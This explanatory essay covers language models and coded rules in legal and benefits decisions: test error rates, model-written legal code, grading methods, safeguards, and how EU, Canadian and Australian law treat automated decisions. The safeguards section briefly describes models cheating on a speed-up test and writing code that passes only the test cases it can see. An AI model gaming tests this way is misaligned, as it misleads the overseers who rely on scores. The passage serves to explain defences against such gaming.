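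In every mistake in the March tests, the model rejected an eligible person or denied a valid claim. When the researchers prompted it to consider each exemption separately, wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 cases, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

When the tests were repeated in April under the same model names, several of the failures had disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the spacecraft scenarios had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on construction insurance had risen from 96.6% to 100%. This improvement is a problem for an office that certified a system using March's results, because the next unannounced change might make the answers worse.

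#### How much the comparison with an engine shows

Simpson and his co-authors work for Aethis, which makes the engine they compared with the models. The engine scored 100% on the 225 scenarios, but the scenarios' answers follow from the formal rules that the engine executes. Like a proof of correctness, the score therefore shows only that the program matches its specification, and a human reader of the same law might disagree with that specification.

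Two further tests are more informative. The engine got all 20 especially difficult insurance scenarios right, but so did GPT-5.4 with its reasoning limited. Three other model configurations each failed the same scenario. On 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal tasks, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. Its lead over Anthropic's models reached 41 percentage points on tasks that apply a rule with several parts. Some of GPT-5.4's larger deficits reflected its sensitivity to prompt format.

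Developers have released stronger models since then, so these error rates are probably out of date. The argument about stability holds up better. An engine's answers change only when somebody changes the rules, whereas an office that relies on a model has to rerun its tests regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself. But stability also preserves mistakes, as when Australia's payment system went on applying "must" after parliament had written "may".

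### Code that stops and code that is quietly wrong

Aethis also uses language models to write the rules that its engine executes. This could make coding a law much cheaper, but if the model misreads the law, the error becomes part of the code.

Some mistakes are obvious. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist, the program stops with an error and an engineer fixes it. Other mistakes produce no error. Suppose a regulation requires claimants to tell the office when a partner starts work, but the model writes a rule that requires the partner to do it. The code runs on every claim and sends warnings to partners instead of claimants.

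In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into a formal language for obligations and permissions. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. Two put obligations on the wrong people, and one measured compliance with the wrong geometry. In one of the three, the comments beside the code described the correct result, so a reviewer who read the comments instead of testing the code would have approved it. This is only an illustration, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and four statements are too few to support an error rate for any model.

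The code can also be hard to read. Wiles gives the example of a rule that anybody who is blond or has no tie on must leave the room. Its full formal version has separate symbols for the person, the time, the tie, the wearing, the blondness and the leaving, and Wiles remarks that no lawyer will ever write such a thing. Lawyers probably won't want to check it either. MYCIN's developers dealt with this problem by having the program translate each rule back into English. An office can do the same, preferably with fixed templates, because a language model asked to describe the code might simply restate the regulation instead of describing what the code does.

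#### Rules that the model leaves out

A missing rule is even harder to notice, since there is no faulty line to find. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads policy documents and turns each duty into a structured record of whom it covers, what it requires, and any conditions or exceptions. Two people independently marked the passages that contained rules, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The researchers then measured how many of these passages the system covered.

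| Document | Passages with rules | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 55% |
| American AI risk framework (NIST) | 33 | 71% |
| American health privacy rule (HIPAA) | 43 | 76% |
| Microsoft's responsible AI standard | 71 | 75% |

The samples are small, and the margin of error for the EU AI Act is plus or minus 20 percentage points. Still, a system that misses between a quarter and half of the relevant passages can't replace a person who reads the whole document. The contents of the records matched less well than the passages, with an average similarity between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gap may come from harmless differences in wording, like those between the three coders of the Copyright Act.

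Datla and colleagues also tried adding one language model as a judge and another to repair whatever the judge criticised. Coverage rose from 93% to 94% with GPT-5-mini but fell from 89% to 80% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Evidently, a model's review can't be relied on as a safeguard until someone has measured its effect.

Merging extracted rules can also lose some of them. The system merged two duties it had extracted from Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act. One was to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias. The other was to ensure that the records of data processing explain why sensitive data was necessary. The researchers treat these as a single obligation. However, a company could do the verification and document it in a technical report but leave its processing records blank, and a check built from the merged rule might not detect the omission.

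### Grading model-written law against records

Researchers usually grade the code a model writes from a law against an answer key they wrote after reading the same law. If the model and the researchers misread a clause in the same way, the code gets full marks. Two teams that double-code a statute from the same briefing run the same risk.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) instead used records of what had happened. In South Korea, small and medium-sized enterprises get tax, finance and procurement benefits, and listed companies state in every annual report whether they qualify. These reports provided 10,901 answers, each for one firm in one year, and none was written to test code.

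The law is difficult because it depends so much on dates. A 2015 reform set new revenue limits, but a transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A firm above the new limits could therefore still qualify in March 2017. The main text of the statute doesn't mention this, so a model or programmer using only that text would misclassify such a firm.

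Bae's handwritten rule agreed with the companies' statements in 83–86% of cases without the transitional provision and 89–90% with it. Lawyers disagree about whether firms covered by the provision get a further three years' grace after March 2018. Bae's reading and the alternative gave different answers for 189 records, and the companies' statements supported Bae's in 130 of them (69%). This is evidence of how people apply the law, but agreement among most companies doesn't settle what the law means. The rule and the statements still disagreed in about 10% of cases, which might be because of mistakes in either the rule or the companies' reports.

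Four language models then wrote versions of the rule from different selections of the law. In this comparison, which Bae had registered in advance, no way of selecting the provisions was better across all four models. For three models, Bae's method of supplying the relevant provisions had a smaller lead when the grading used the companies' records than when it used Bae's rule.

Some of that shrinkage occurs because the rule and the records disagree on some cases. Suppose Bae's rule agrees with the records 90% of the time. A perfect copy scores 100% against the rule and 90% against the records. A version that matches the rule on only 80% of cases, with its differences spread at random, scores 80% and 74%. The lead falls from 20 points to 16 even though neither version has changed. A researcher who reported only the comparison with their own rule would still overstate how much the method helps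 in practice.

Two smaller comparisons show other problems caused by dates and judgement. In American income tax, applying the previous year's law changes the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns tested. In Germany, hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations, and insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among the sites below the minimum, the share entitled to operate anyway rose from 34% to 64%. Deciding whether doubts are justified and substantial takes judgement, so better code would not have predicted the insurers' decisions, and the sensible design is to send those cases to a person.

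### Safeguards for models that grade, write or apply rules

#### Model-written rules as drafts

In Handschuh and colleagues' Model as Author pattern, a language model drafts rules, but the engine never runs them unchecked. A program tests each draft on a set of cases before and after the change, and lists which cases newly pass, which newly fail and which conclusions have changed. A person then decides whether to adopt the draft.

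Suppose the benefits office asks a model to add the exception for injury compensation. The model's draft fixes the three cases that prompted the request but also changes the result for 12 claimants with ordinary savings. A caseworker can see from those 12 cases, without understanding the code, that the draft treats every large deposit as compensation. The draft should also name the legal provision behind each line, because a model's code needs to be traceable to the law as much as a programmer's does.

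The same caution should apply to decisions. Aethis has begun a controlled pilot in British immigration law in which its system prepares assessments and solicitors still make the decisions.

#### Hidden test cases

If a model can see the test cases, it can write code that passes only those cases. The office should therefore hide some cases from both the model and the engineer who prompts it, and take the answers from records or from people who had no part in the draft.

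A draft that is wrong about 2% of claims has a 36% chance of passing 50 random cases (0.98⁵⁰) and a 2% chance of passing 200. A person should therefore add cases that specifically test limits, dates and exceptions to exceptions.

Reporting a failure back to the model also uses up a hidden test case, because the model can write the next draft to fit that case. The office should keep a final set of cases unused until it is ready to launch. After that, it can rerun the set on a schedule to catch unannounced changes in the model, as long as nobody uses the results to revise the rules.

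#### Different kinds of grader

A coded checker can't detect intentions, and a confident tone can mislead a model that grades answers, so it makes sense to use both. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a test in which a model has to speed up a program. A timing script that the model can't edit measures the speed, and a separate model counts the attempts that involved cheating. With the script alone, a program that skipped half of the work could look like a great success.

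As with double coding, a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so another copy of the same model with slightly different instructions adds little.

Developers should also keep at least one grader out of the reward. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises the reward, so a measure that counts towards it gradually stops being an independent check, as happened with the word counts in Google's run. For the same reason, developers who want to use a model's written reasoning to detect cheating should leave that reasoning out of the reward.

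#### People reading samples

Somebody still has to read the model's output. If a caseworker reads 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no serious mistakes, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%. Across 10,000 claims, such mistakes could still affect nearly 100 people.

Reviewers who read a random sample of answers should also read the highest-scoring ones, because answers the grader overrates are concentrated there. A rubric for refusal letters might give top marks to letters that mention every criterion in a single unreadable paragraph. A caseworker would notice the problem after reading two or three of these letters, but it would not show in the average score, which the letters would raise.

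The readers also need the power to stop a launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the 2025 version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it because the scores and the user trial looked good. An office can avoid the same argument by deciding beforehand how many bad letters in a sample of 300 will delay the launch, whatever the average score.

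## How the law treats the three kinds of rule

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, and whether the law requires any of them can depend on where a rule came from. The European Union's AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, which excludes many coded rules. Other laws, including the EU's data protection law, apply to automated decisions whatever the source of the rule.

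### What counts as AI in the European Union

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers systems whether or not they keep learning after launch.

The word "infers" excludes most ordinary software. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, a passage from the Act's preamble, leaves out systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It includes machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from knowledge that people have encoded. An expert rule can fit both descriptions, because people define all of it and it encodes their knowledge.

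The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were meant to help with such cases, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the first published version in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

Part of the problem predates the Act. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 policy documents and found that most legal definitions derive from the OECD's, and that revisions to the OECD definition had made the ambiguities worse. Definitions with this common origin can still classify similar programs differently. The OECD used the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of AI. The Commission's guidelines say that a chess program is not AI if it looks ahead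 and scores positions by a fixed formula, which is roughly how Deep Blue worked. Yet the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques.

### The benefit check under the definition

If the benefits office were in an EU country, its coded rule, which flags claims with more than £10,000 in savings, would almost certainly fall outside the Act. The guidelines exclude "basic data processing", and one of their examples is a database search for every customer who bought a certain product last month. Searching for every claimant above a savings limit is the same operation.

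Whether the caseworkers' scorecard counts as AI is open to dispute. The guidelines count expert systems as AI and mention early programs for medical diagnosis, so MYCIN would qualify. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act also include "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI technologies that inspection bodies can apply to assess. But the guidelines exclude "classical heuristics", meaning predefined rules based on experience, and mention in passing "non-AI" expert systems in medical devices without explaining how these differ from expert systems that count as AI.

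A scorecard that adds up four numbers looks more like a heuristic than like MYCIN's chains of rules. But the office could write the same knowledge as if-then rules and run them in an engine that chains them. The Act would probably cover that version, even though both versions would flag the same claims, which is a strange result for a law meant to protect claimants.

The learned rule is harder to classify than it should be. A program fitted it to labelled investigations, much like one of the guidelines' examples of machine learning, fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. But the office used logistic regression, and another paragraph of the guidelines excludes "linear or logistic regression methods" from the definition because they don't go beyond basic data processing.

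This paragraph could exclude every logistic regression, however much it affects people, or only software that speeds up calculations, such as weather simulations. The narrower reading seems better, because the paragraph appears under a heading about improving mathematical optimisation, the examples that follow are about speeding up calculations, and the preamble includes machine learning without an exception for old methods. Still, an agency could make a respectable case for the broad reading. The choice could decide whether the exclusion covers the logistic regression that the French family benefits agency uses to score more than 32 million people.

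The guidelines also exclude any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" can achieve. Their examples are trivial, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but taken literally, the exclusion would cover much more. The two-fact bail scorecard performed as well as a random forest, so a developer could argue that the random forest isn't AI.

### Article 10 and training data

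Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those that decide on public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, includes a system that flags benefit applications for investigation. This system is high-risk even though a person then decides whether there was fraud, because the flag can delay or suspend a payment.

The same page distinguishes between uses of a language model. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the claimant's age, is exempt if the caseworker has to review what it provides.

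*Article 10* of the EU AI Act currently requires developers who train high-risk systems on data to use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also address where the data came from, how people labelled it and which gaps matter.

They also have to state what they assume the data measures. The makers of the American hospital software would have had to say that they were using cost to stand for medical need, and somebody might then have objected. They must also look for biases, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, as when an office sends its investigators to North because it found overpayments there last year.

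If a high-risk system involves no training, these requirements apply only to the data used to test it. If the scorecard does count as AI, the office would need a representative set of test claims, but Article 10 wouldn't require it to interview more than one caseworker or record the reason for each warning sign. The Act's other duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply whether or not the system was trained on data. An agency using a high-risk system must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative.

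Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which the Dutch student-grant agency didn't have. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. Previously only developers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Now developers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI can too. They have to show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, restrict who sees the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

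The new article covers only AI, so if an agency's coded rule falls outside the definition of AI, the agency would need another legal basis to run the same test, even if the rule treated one group just as badly.

#### Dates after the 2026 amendment

No high-risk system has to comply with Article 10 yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow were late. The amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, shortly before the duties would have applied.

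| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI and most prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as benefits and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends no later than 2 August 2030. A welfare model launched in 2027 could therefore run for about three years before Article 10 applied to it.

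### Laws that apply to the decision

#### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

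The article does not distinguish between a savings limit, a scorecard and a regression. The difficult word is "solely", because an organisation could have a person approve whatever the computer recommends.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the lender made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer properly for the score, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score. The ruling was about credit, but a fraud flag that caseworkers nearly always follow looks similar.

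In February 2025 the court ruled on what such a person can find out. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different facts would have changed the result might be.

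The weights of 1.2 and 0.7 in the benefits office's learned rule would mean little to a claimant. It would be more useful to tell them that their estimated probability of overpayment was 11% and would have been about 4% if their rent had been lower than their income.

Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed new wording in November 2025, as part of a package separate from the AI Act amendment. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating that package in April 2026.

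#### Canada's directive

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that assists or replaces a human decision maker's judgement. Its definition includes rules-based systems, regression and machine learning, so the directive would cover all three versions of the benefit check.

Before launching a system, a federal department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to its likely effects on people. Departments must also consult their lawyers from the concept stage, test for unintended bias and tell people how to challenge a decision. Systems at the second level or above also need a peer review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

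The directive is in force. The government updated it in June 2025 and gave older systems until June 2026 to meet the new requirements. But it is an internal policy rather than a statute, and it doesn't bind provinces or private companies.

#### Australia's reforms

The Robodebt inquiry recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said agencies should explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. The inquiry included business rules because Robodebt used no machine learning.

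In 2026 the Attorney-General led a federal government move to regulate automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A separate proposal, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, is also about automated decisions rather than AI.

A narrower change is already law in Australia. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. "Computer program" covers a division by 26 as well as a neural network. But a general notice in a privacy policy wouldn't have shown anyone that the division was wrong.

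### Testing both approaches on past failures

Supporters of source-specific law can point out that learned rules have faults other rules can't have. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a law firm's copy of another passage in the Act's preamble, gives the official reasoning that good data matters especially when a system involves training, because poor data can make the system a source of discrimination. A duty to audit labels would be pointless for a savings limit, which has no labels. A narrow definition also spares offices that filter spreadsheets a lot of paperwork.

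Rotterdam's welfare model supports this argument. It would clearly count as AI, and Article 10 would have required its developers to examine how investigators had chosen the training cases and to justify recording praise and complaints as the same number. If the Dutch student-grant profile counted as AI, Article 10 would have required an account of where the data behind its weights came from.

The same law would not have covered Robodebt, because the guidelines give software that calculates an average as an example of basic data processing, which the law excludes. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework would probably not have been covered either. Even if it had been, Article 10 would have applied only to its testing data, and the fault was in the instructions that testers were checking it against.

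That system also weakens the claim that coded rules are easy to inspect, because Deloitte found no documentation linking the statute to the system's code.

Source-neutral laws would have covered both Australian systems, but they might not have prevented the harm. An individual right like Article 22's helps people who know that a decision is wrong and have the energy to fight it. Robodebt already invited people to prove that they owed nothing, and many couldn't. Canada's duty to consult lawyers might not have been enough either, because Australian officials had legal advice about averaging before Robodebt began. A published assessment and an outside peer review would have been harder to evade, and a reviewer who tested Robodebt on a person with uneven earnings would have found the fault.

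Australia's "must" and "may" error would have been harder to catch under Canada's rules, which require departments to review an assessment on a schedule and when a system's functions or scope change. In Australia the law changed but the system didn't, so only the scheduled review could have helped. A duty to review the system whenever the underlying statute changes would have dealt with the problem directly.

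Laws about automated decisions may not cover tools that only assist people. Dutch officials chose which students to visit, so Article 22 probably didn't apply to the selection, and the court rejected the evidence under discrimination law instead. Canada's directive would cover a similar profile because it includes assistive tools. But a general instruction to test for bias is less useful to an engineer than Article 10's specific questions about labels, gaps and assumptions.

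Both Australian schemes were unlawful under ordinary social security law, whatever kind of software ran them. Australia lacked an effective duty to check before people lost money. Whether an agency has that duty should depend on what the rule can do to people, because an error in a simple formula can still leave someone unable to pay the rent. The rule's source should determine what the agency checks. Canada's levels reasonably address the worry about spreadsheets, because a rule that hardly affects anyone carries few duties, even if it is technically an automated decision.
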